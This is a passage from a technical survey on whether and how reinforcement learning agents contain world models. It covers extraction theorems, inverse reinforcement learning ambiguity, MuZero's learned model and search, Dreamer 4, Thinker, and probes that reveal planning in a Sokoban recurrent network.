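For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound is about 0.22 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, still gives a bound of 0.22 at n = 101. For any failure rate δ below 1, an observer can make the estimate as accurate as they like by using long enough goals. Rare events are the exception in practice, because for P = 0.01 the bound at n = 101 is 0.014, larger than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore encode very little about unlikely transitions.

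The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 when the agent pushes it, and an observer wants to learn this probability. The observer gives the agent this goal: either press a red button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times, or press a blue button, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times.

After pressing a button, the agent can do nothing better than keep returning to the closed door and pushing, so its choice of button reveals which outcome it treats as more likely. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses blue when k is 0, 1 or 2, and red when k is 3 or more. The observer divides 3, the first k at which the agent presses red, by 10 and estimates 0.3.

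The exact match is a coincidence, since an agent facing a door that opens with probability 0.27 would switch at the same point. More pushes give a finer estimate, while a less competent agent makes it less reliable. With δ = 0.4, for example, the agent could already press red at k = 2, and the observer would estimate 0.2. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because pressing the button counts as one step and each push counts as two, one for the push and one for its result. The bounds for n = 11 and n = 101 therefore correspond to 5 and 50 pushes.

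The observer only has to ask for the agent's first action, and can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The proof requires the agent to be competent only on the either-or goals that the procedure uses, a small fraction of all possible goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw, and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the agents' policies. At a maximum goal depth of 100, the mean error in its estimates fell from 0.156 for agents with 500 steps to 0.032 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but a low average failure rate was enough for accurate estimates.

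Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the error was still 0.155 at a depth of 600, probably because the procedure was recovering the agents' own mistaken beliefs. These agents had world models by design, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure, not whether model-free training would produce a world model.

### Agents that reveal less

A second result in the same paper is that if an agent's goals must come true at the next step, even a perfect policy places no limits on any transition probability. The agent only needs to identify which action is most likely to reach the target. If pushing a door works better than knocking, it pushes, whether the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal and the observer learns nothing. A world model becomes necessary only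 when goals extend over several steps.

Agents with a single fixed goal also reveal much less about their environment than agents that accept many. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that in an environment with n states and m actions, an optimal policy for one reward function carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, if the observer starts by treating all possible environments as equally likely. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments, so an observer who learns the policy can rule out all but 1/mⁿ of them.

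For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities, and each could take unlimited bits to state exactly. At the junction with two rooms, an observer who sees an optimal agent turn left learns one bit, that Left is better. The observer doesn't learn whether Left is better because of where it leads or because of what is there. The calculation applies only to optimal policies, and the paper leaves imperfect ones to future work.

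### Information without a module

The extraction theorem shows that a policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent has a separate world model or that it plans.

Suppose two agents have identical policies. One keeps a table of transition probabilities and plans with it whenever a goal arrives. The other uses a precomputed lookup table of the right action for every situation and goal. Because the procedure uses only the policy, it extracts the same probabilities from both. In the planning agent, an engineer could change the door's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and every choice that depends on the door would change accordingly. The lookup table has no entry for that probability, so the engineer would have to find and rewrite every action that depends on it. So only the planning agent has a world model that passes the tests for a module.

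Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The version that Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published in conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer than "need" to what the proof establishes. They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. A network trained by model-free methods, learning only from reward, could still become competent at many long goals, but the theorem implies that its policy would then contain a model of its environment in some form.

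Extraction requires only the policy, but it assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best available, so it can miss knowledge that the agent plans too poorly to use. A probe can find such knowledge, but it requires access to the network's internal activity.

The method can also be used for agents with false beliefs. If the observer instead assumes that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model rather than the true probabilities. For the participant in the two-step task who thinks one character is unlucky, it would recover her mistaken version of the task, provided she planned well with it.

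### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below ½. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and blue would succeed half the time on every either-or goal. Since the best policy succeeds at most 100% of the time, the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy would never exceed ½, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. When δ is below ½, the agent has to favour the better option if that option is sufficiently more likely to succeed. The estimate is less precise than for a deterministic agent. With 50 pushes, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the error bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for a deterministic agent.

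Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent cannot see the whole state. It holds even when all states look the same, because the either-or goals have no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can move at random and will eventually push the door ten times. Its only decision is which button to press, and for that it must know the odds. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without knowing it has. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly and know nothing about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension is correct, but it does not show that an agent with poor sensors would learn to track its surroundings.

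Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* addresses part of this problem by assuming that the environment can return to its starting point, so that an observer can recreate a history and query the agent again. Then an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of what it will observe, rather than of the hidden states. Recreating a history approximately instead of exactly adds only a small error and makes the procedure exponentially more efficient.

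Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The either-or goal for 50 pushes, written out in full, lists about 10¹⁵ sequences of successes and failures. Each simpler goal offers only two, such as one success or three failures in a row. For the sticky door, their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7³ = 0.343, so a perfect agent goes for the failures. Offered one success or four failures in a row, it goes for the success, since 0.7⁴ is only 0.24. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the door's success probability lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

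In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the limit on failure for every goal with a limit on average failure across goals. The agent may randomise, and it bets on whether something will happen after a given sequence of actions. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. An agent that bets against it a tenth of the time wins 74% of its bets instead of the best possible 80%. Its failure rate is the shortfall as a fraction of that best rate, which is 0.075. When the probability is close to ½, betting on the less likely outcome barely raises the failure rate. A low average failure rate therefore shows that the agent can predict events whose probability is far from ½, but not whether it can predict those close to ½.

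These bets show only whether a probability is above or below ½. To measure it, an observer can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows where the agent switches, as varying k does for the door.

Nayebi also proves that agents with incomplete observations need memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, each with a high chance of winning. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories will do badly on at least one of them, so an agent with a low enough average failure rate must have a memory that does. A related result, on "informational modularity", shows that if the tests fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions each group requires. This does not imply separate modules, because a single tangled pattern of activity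 could preserve all the distinctions.

Even an exact model of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome does not determine what would have happened after a different action. Nayebi shows this with a case of the following form. Imagine two lamps, each with buttons 1 and 2. In the first lamp, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light comes on, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the toss also decides, but button 2 reverses its result. Either button lights either lamp half the time, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if button 1 has just lit the lamp, pressing button 2 instead would also have lit the first lamp but not the second.

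### Patchy world models

A limit on failure across all goals is a demanding assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that reacts only to the current state and its goal will exceed any failure limit below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. This is compatible with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum goal depth, but it suggests that real agents will know some parts of their environment much better than others.

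Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Their either-or goals can be met by exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes. With ten pushes at the sticky door, a perfect agent prefers three openings to two, so P is at least 3/11, and prefers three to four, so P is at most 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.32. The possible range narrows in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In their grid-world experiments at n = 100, the error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for that of Richens and colleagues.

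This precision requires the true probability of a transition or a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator, because the procedure checks the agent's choices against that value before certifying the transition. An engineer can therefore use the procedure to test whether the agent knows something the engineer already knows, but not to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. It was designed to plan with a model, like the agents in the earlier experiment.

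They also show that, without an outside check, if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would be competent. An agent that keeps betting that the door will open more than five times in ten is acting badly if the door opens 30% of the time, but well if it opens 80%. An observer who sees only the bets cannot tell whether the agent is wrong about the door, is bad at arithmetic, or likes pressing blue.

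### Dividing a policy into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best action, or chooses better actions more often than worse ones. People make systematic mistakes, so in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without such an assumption.

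They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It does not have to look ahead, and it includes all of the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce that policy. Many pairs do. Here are five for the agent that turns left at the junction, towards room A:

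| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best room | 10 in room A, 6 in room B |
| Turns left whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for turning left, 0 for turning right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for turning left, 0 for turning right |
| Looks ahead and picks the worst room | −10 in room A, −6 in room B |

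The three middle rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which an observer can construct for any policy without understanding it. The first pair has a fixed planner, which returns the same policy whatever the reward function is, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. The second has a greedy planner and a reward for doing whatever the policy does. The third reverses the signs of the second pair's planner and reward.

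Further experiments do not help, because the complete policy already includes how the agent responds to them. For example, if an observer shows the agent that room A is now empty, the agent turns right. The fixed planner reproduces this response too, since it returns the whole policy.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the shortest possible. The pair in the last row is about as simple as the one in the first, because it only adds minus signs. An observer who prefers the simplest pair therefore cannot tell whether the agent wants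 to be in room A or wants to avoid it.

These results hold for any programming language in which the extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a sensible description of a person is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description has to include such details, whereas a degenerate one treats everything the person does as intended, or nothing. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so some of the detail depends on who is judging. The argument about length is plausible for humans but much weaker for a simple artificial agent, whose true planner and reward might be very short.

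The ambiguity could cause a machine that tries to help someone by inferring their reward function to serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, there is a compatible reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Policy, goal and world model

Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as completing a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem adds the third case, extracting a world model from a policy and its goals.

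| What the observer knows | What the observer can work out | What else this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and world model | An optimal policy | Enough computation |
| Policy and world model | The goal | A competent agent, seen in several environments |
| Policy and goals | The world model | A competent agent, with many goals of several steps |
| Policy alone | Neither | |

The two theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about the agent's competence. Richens and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's goals and that there is a limit to how badly the agent pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer a perfect world model but set no such limit, so even with that model the observer cannot work out the agent's goal.

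Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people want or how they err. They call these "normative assumptions", because no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that buyers choose what they prefer. This often works, but people can fail at achievable tasks without wanting to fail. Other methods assume particular biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions.

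The other reply is to look inside the agent. Both theorems treat a policy as a mapping from inputs to actions, so they use no evidence about how the agent computes it. The shortest program for a chess policy might well consist of a search procedure and a position evaluator. A fixed planner would contain both under a single label, but a researcher who opened the program could still find them and test them separately. Likewise, intervening on the junction agent's list of rewards would show that the agent has a separate part that works as a goal, which the fixed planner's description leaves out.

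Interventions cannot determine the sign of the values, because picking the highest of 10 and 6 and picking the lowest of −10 and −6 describe the same mechanism. An engineer who wants to send the agent to room B can use either description. But the difference matters to someone trying to help a person, and choosing between the descriptions requires an assumption about how the mechanism relates to what the person wants.

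## MuZero: a planner designed in parts

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, laid out MuZero's parts before training it, whereas most trained networks have no visible parts and researchers must look for them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program plays board games and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the programmed rules of chess, shogi and Go to search through possible moves. MuZero instead searches using a model it learns from the games it plays. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the best model-free program of the time on 42 of 57 Atari games, where planners had long lagged behind model-free programs.

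### One decision

MuZero consists of three learned functions and a search procedure that its designers wrote by hand. The functions are:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, an array of numbers. In Atari, h compresses the last 32 screens and actions into 9,216 numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each action, and a value v. The superscript k counts imagined steps, so s⁰ describes the present and s³ describes a situation three moves ahead.

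Monte Carlo tree search combines them. It grows a tree of possible futures, with s⁰ at the root. Each pass, called a simulation, follows actions down the tree until it reaches one that the search has not yet tried from that state. Then g predicts a reward and a new hidden state, and f predicts the new state's policy and value. The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end, discounting later amounts, and averages the total into the Q value of each action on the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

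At every state it passes through, the search takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from this state, ΣN is the total for all actions, and P(a) is the probability that f gave to a. The search rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1. The factor c is 1.25 + log((ΣN + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 unless the tree is very large. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy favours and the search has neglected. Suppose the search has taken 16 actions from a position with three possible moves:

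| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The search follows B, although A has the higher average so far. If this simulation returns 0.35, the average for B falls to (3 × 0.55 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.50 and its score to 0.81, so the next simulation goes to C. If f had given C a probability of 0.02, C would have scored only 0.45. If the averages then stayed the same, the search would not return to C for more than 300 simulations.

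After its simulations, MuZero picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visit count. If moves A, B and C have 12, 4 and 1 visits, it chooses A 71% of the time. Late in Atari training, it first raises the counts to the fourth power, which increases the probability of choosing A to 99%.

AlphaZero's search also used the rules of the game to determine which moves were legal and when a game was over. MuZero is given the legal moves only for the actual position, so deeper in the tree its search can consider illegal moves or play on after checkmate. In practice, f quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur, and the network learns to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended.

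### What the hidden state has to contain

MuZero trains its three functions together on recorded games. It encodes a position with h and then applies g five times, using the actions the agent really took. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets:

loss = Σ [ error(rᵏ, observed reward) + error(vᵏ, later return) + error(pᵏ, search visits) ] + a penalty on large weights

In board games, the later return is the final result. In Atari, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the value of the position that follows. The policy is trained to match the share of visits each move received in the search, so f learns to predict the outcome of a search without running one, and a better f improves the next search.

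The loss does not compare the hidden state that g predicts with the one that h later computes from the real screen, and the hidden state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network can learn its own version of the game's rules, provided that planning with them works well. If rooms A and B at the junction each held a reward of 6, MuZero could use the same hidden state for both, because everything it has to predict is the same for both rooms. If it did, and somebody then emptied room A, the model would have no separate entry for A to correct.

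Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard that such a model has to meet. Take a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number. A model can then compute, for every state, the expected reward for following π for one step plus the discounted v of the state that follows:

T v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

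Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets and for every state.

For example, suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability and brings no immediate reward. If x is worth 4 and y is worth 8, the action is worth 6, ignoring discounting. A model that predicts the action always leads to a third state, also worth 6, is wrong about where the action leads but right about its value. This equivalence holds only for the functions in the chosen set. If the value of x drops to 0, the true value of the action becomes 4, while the model still gives 6.

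Grimm and colleagues prove that enlarging either the set of policies or the set of functions leaves fewer adequate models, until only the true one remains. The earlier example had 20 states, 5 actions and 1,900 independent transition probabilities. With five sufficiently different policies and ten functions, the adequate models for that example have at most 1,000 degrees of freedom. With twenty functions, only the true model is adequate. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes an agent that can pursue many goals.

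A less complete model needs less capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained small models on simple tasks, including a grid of four rooms and a pole balanced on a cart. They trained some models to predict transitions as accurately as possible and others to be value equivalent. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when they were most restricted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification", which is correct about values even where it is wrong about observations.

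The original g is also deterministic, so it predicts a single next state even when the outcome depends on chance. The same survey describes a 2022 extension that inserts a chance step between the agent's action and the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other work that MuZero influenced, on learning from less experience, learning from fixed data sets and handling more complicated actions.

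### What MuZero's model learned

Training with a loss that rewards value equivalence does not guarantee that the model achieves it. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, with 30 agents for each of the first two tasks. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions earned in the real environment.

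For the agents' own behaviour, the models' predictions were almost perfect one step ahead, but the errors grew steadily up to ten steps (five in Breakout), even though training had covered predictions of that length. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

MuZero's value predictions were less accurate for policies other than the agent's own. In the pole task, He and colleagues ranked all 256 possible sequences of eight moves by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences, as it was in the other two tasks. In the pole and landing tasks, models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the policies that the same agents adopted later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model predicts that policy's value incorrectly.

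To test how well the search works with the model alone, He and colleagues gave every move the same prior probability P and replaced the value function with random play inside the model. In the pole task, this search worked to some extent, but much less well than with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in the landing task and Breakout.

Restoring the learned policy helped. With enough simulations, planning then did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though the gain was much smaller than with a perfect simulator. In Breakout, planning never did better than the policy alone. In the pole task, the search visited futures that the model predicted more accurately when the learned policy guided it, which may explain why the policy matters so much. In the example with three moves, a P of 0.02 keeps the search away from C. If the agent hardly ever plays C, the model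 has had little training on what follows it, and its predictions there are probably poor. So P speeds up the search and also makes it less likely to rely on the model's wrong predictions.

The test was harder on the model than ordinary play. MuZero normally stops at the edge of its search tree and uses f's value estimate. Without a value function, the search relied on the model for up to 16, 128 and 32 steps in the three tasks, but training had covered only 10, 10 and 5. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the learned model did as well as a perfect simulator, even in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. The two results are compatible because the Go searches also had the learned policy to guide them.

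A related fault appears in the many planners that generate an imagined state as a target and then plan how to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that most of them accept targets the agent can never reach. Adding a part that estimates whether a target is reachable improved several kinds of planner. MuZero has no such part, but its policy indirectly serves some of the same purpose.

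### Planning in training and planning in play

MuZero uses its search to choose moves during training, to give the policy something to learn from, and to choose moves after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

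| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| Choosing moves in training | 66.7 |
| Computing the policy's training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of planning therefore came during training. With the search switched off after training, the policy still scored between 88 and 100 in six of the eight tasks. It had stored what earlier searches found, which makes it an amortised policy. In the other two tasks, Go and swinging up a double pendulum, it scored 55.5 and 32.6. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw a similar contrast between Atari and Go. In Atari, MuZero played well using its policy alone, and longer searches stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Longer searches helped much more in Go.

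Search helps training in different ways in different games, which the median doesn't show. In Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues' agent scored 0 when it used search in training only to choose moves, but 69.4 when it used search only for the policy's targets. In the Atari game Hero, an agent that used search only to choose moves in training scored 109.4, slightly better than the full program.

Hamrick and colleagues found that search trees only two steps deep produced reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go. They concluded that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning.

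The trained agents were also tested on new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly, and beyond 125 simulations it made the agents worse. Planning with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes. A model alone did not let the agents adapt, because the policy and values guiding the search had not adapted.

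### Whether the parts are modules

The search procedure is the part of MuZero that comes closest to a module. An engineer can change the number of simulations without retraining anything. The interface is also narrow, because the search needs only rewards, values and probabilities from the other parts to choose where to go next, and it passes the hidden states along without using their contents.

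However, the learned parts depend heavily on the original search. Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and then picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced g. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the best was much worse than following the policy without any search. Because the simulator was perfect, the errors must have come from the values, which, like the model, were unreliable for moves the policy seldom made.

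The dynamics function, g, passes some of the tests for a module. Its role is clear, and Hamrick and colleagues were able to replace it with a simulator, which raised the median score by about two percentage points. But g cannot easily move to another system, because its hidden states work only with the f trained alongside it. Researchers also disagree about what to call such a part. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that reinforcement learning often defines a world model narrowly, as a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while many others in AI mean a general-purpose simulator. MuZero's g has the form described by the narrow definition but is far from a general-purpose simulator.

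The weakness is clearest when MuZero needs a new goal. An engineer would have to change the rewards in g and both outputs of f, which share some of their layers. Even that might fail, because training did not require h and g to keep any detail that did not matter for the old goal. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was somewhat more accurate and it usually learned faster at first, but the overall pattern of results did not change. They did not test whether it could take on a new goal more easily.

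### Dreamer: a world model used for practice

Unlike MuZero's model, Dreamer's world model learns to predict what the agent will see, whether or not that matters for reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on DreamerV3, tested this design by cutting off one training signal at a time. The agent's performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing images, and less on the signal from rewards and values.

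*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training. First, a network with 2 billion weights learns to predict the video from past frames and actions. It then also learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict reward for each of 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practises inside the predicted game, which changes only the small output networks for policy and value while the main network stays frozen.

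Information flows from the world model to the part that handles the task, but not back. The agent's task can therefore affect predictions only through the agent's actions. Without this restriction, the network might learn to predict diamonds whenever the agent's task is to find them, whatever actions the agent takes.

The researchers also checked the world model without the policy. A person with a mouse and keyboard took the policy's place and tried 16 tasks inside the predicted game, such as building a wall. The model responded accurately enough for the person to complete 14 of them, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. This world model is a much better module than MuZero's g by the test of reuse, because a completely different decision-maker could use it.

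In one experiment, the model was trained on video of the whole game, but the data included the players' key presses only for the ordinary landscape. What it learned about actions there also transferred to the game's two other worlds, which look very different. It predicted the effects of actions in them with 76% to 80% of the accuracy of a model trained with all the key presses.

The world model can run without the policy, but the policy needs the world model because it takes the model's internal activity as input. The world model is also limited as a simulator, since its memory covers only 9.6 seconds and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

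In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, to imitate the same recordings, and it made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Like its predecessors, Dreamer 4 does not compare possible futures when it plays, so a task outside the original 20 would require more practice, though not necessarily a new world model.

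### Thinker: learning how to search

MuZero's designers specified how it searches, but the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to search. Before each real move, it usually takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model. At each step, it chooses an action to try and decides whether to continue from the predicted state or return to the current real state. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent learns to use them only insofar as they lead to better real moves. It could learn something like MuZero's search, try every short sequence of actions, or ignore the model.

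In Sokoban, this agent solved 94.5% of puzzles after 50 million frames of training, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. The designers helped it considerably. After each imaginary step, the agent receives a summary of what it has tried, including the average and best predicted return for each action and how often it has tried each one, so it has to learn only how to use these statistics, not how to compute them. MuZero's search keeps much the same statistics.

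Thinker has a separate world model, but a single policy both proposes imaginary actions and chooses real ones. Unlike in MuZero, an engineer therefore could not replace the search while keeping the rest. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), which studies why an agent would learn to take mental actions that earn no reward, suggests Thinker's design as a starting point for further work.

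The imaginary steps take place outside the policy network, so an observer can watch them without using a probe. In one Sokoban puzzle, the agent tried out four sequences of moves, each pushing boxes towards their targets, and then followed the third for its next five moves. The plan was visible in the predicted screens before the agent carried it out.

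## A Sokoban network that learned to plan without being given a model

MuZero, Dreamer and Thinker have world models because their designers built them in. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network without a built-in one to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and it behaved much like a planner. In later studies, researchers found plans inside networks of the same design, along with much of the mechanism that produces them.

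### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player sees a warehouse from above and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

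*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

Their deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square. To update a square, the layer takes weighted sums of the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The weights that connect one channel to another form a small grid called a kernel, and the layer applies the same kernels at every square.

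The most studied version has three layers and runs all three in sequence three times, or "ticks", before each move. A small final network turns the last layer's activity into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. All of the training was model-free.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues tested for planning by looking for effects it ought to have: the agent should cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time. They did not want the test to depend on what happens inside the agent, and asked what one should say about a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

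After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent that simulated futures with a built-in model solved 84%. The DRC agent's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. When the researchers trained it on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.

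Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra time by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept running. These "thinking steps" raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They did not help a recurrent network whose memory was not arranged like the board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of the DRC network with 1.29 million weights and released it for others to study. Six thinking steps let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels and made it less greedy. In the levels it solved only with these steps, the agent without them had pushed its first box onto a target four steps too early on average.

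The agent also had a habit of walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few moves of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. In another test, the researchers replaced each circle with as many thinking steps as the circle had moves. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to pace because this gave it more computing time.

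We would expect all this from a planner, but Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out that the network had instead learned a complicated set of rules, which might also need several ticks to compute.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Thomas Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, one that matches the narrower definition of planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained their own DRC agent and looked inside it for evidence of each condition.

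They first probed for two concepts, each of which labels every square of the board. The first label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so an observer can only determine them after the level is over.

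Each probe read the 32 numbers at a single square and had only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely improved them, so the network stores its prediction about a square at the matching place in its memory.

When the labels are drawn on the board as arrows, they form chains that connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw some chains grow forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets from tick to tick, often several at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it is efficient because the two ends can meet in the middle. In one level, the chain at first ran through a short corridor, but the agent could not have got behind the box to push it that way. A few ticks later, the chain followed a longer route that worked. In other levels, two chains led to the same target until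 one of them switched to a free target.

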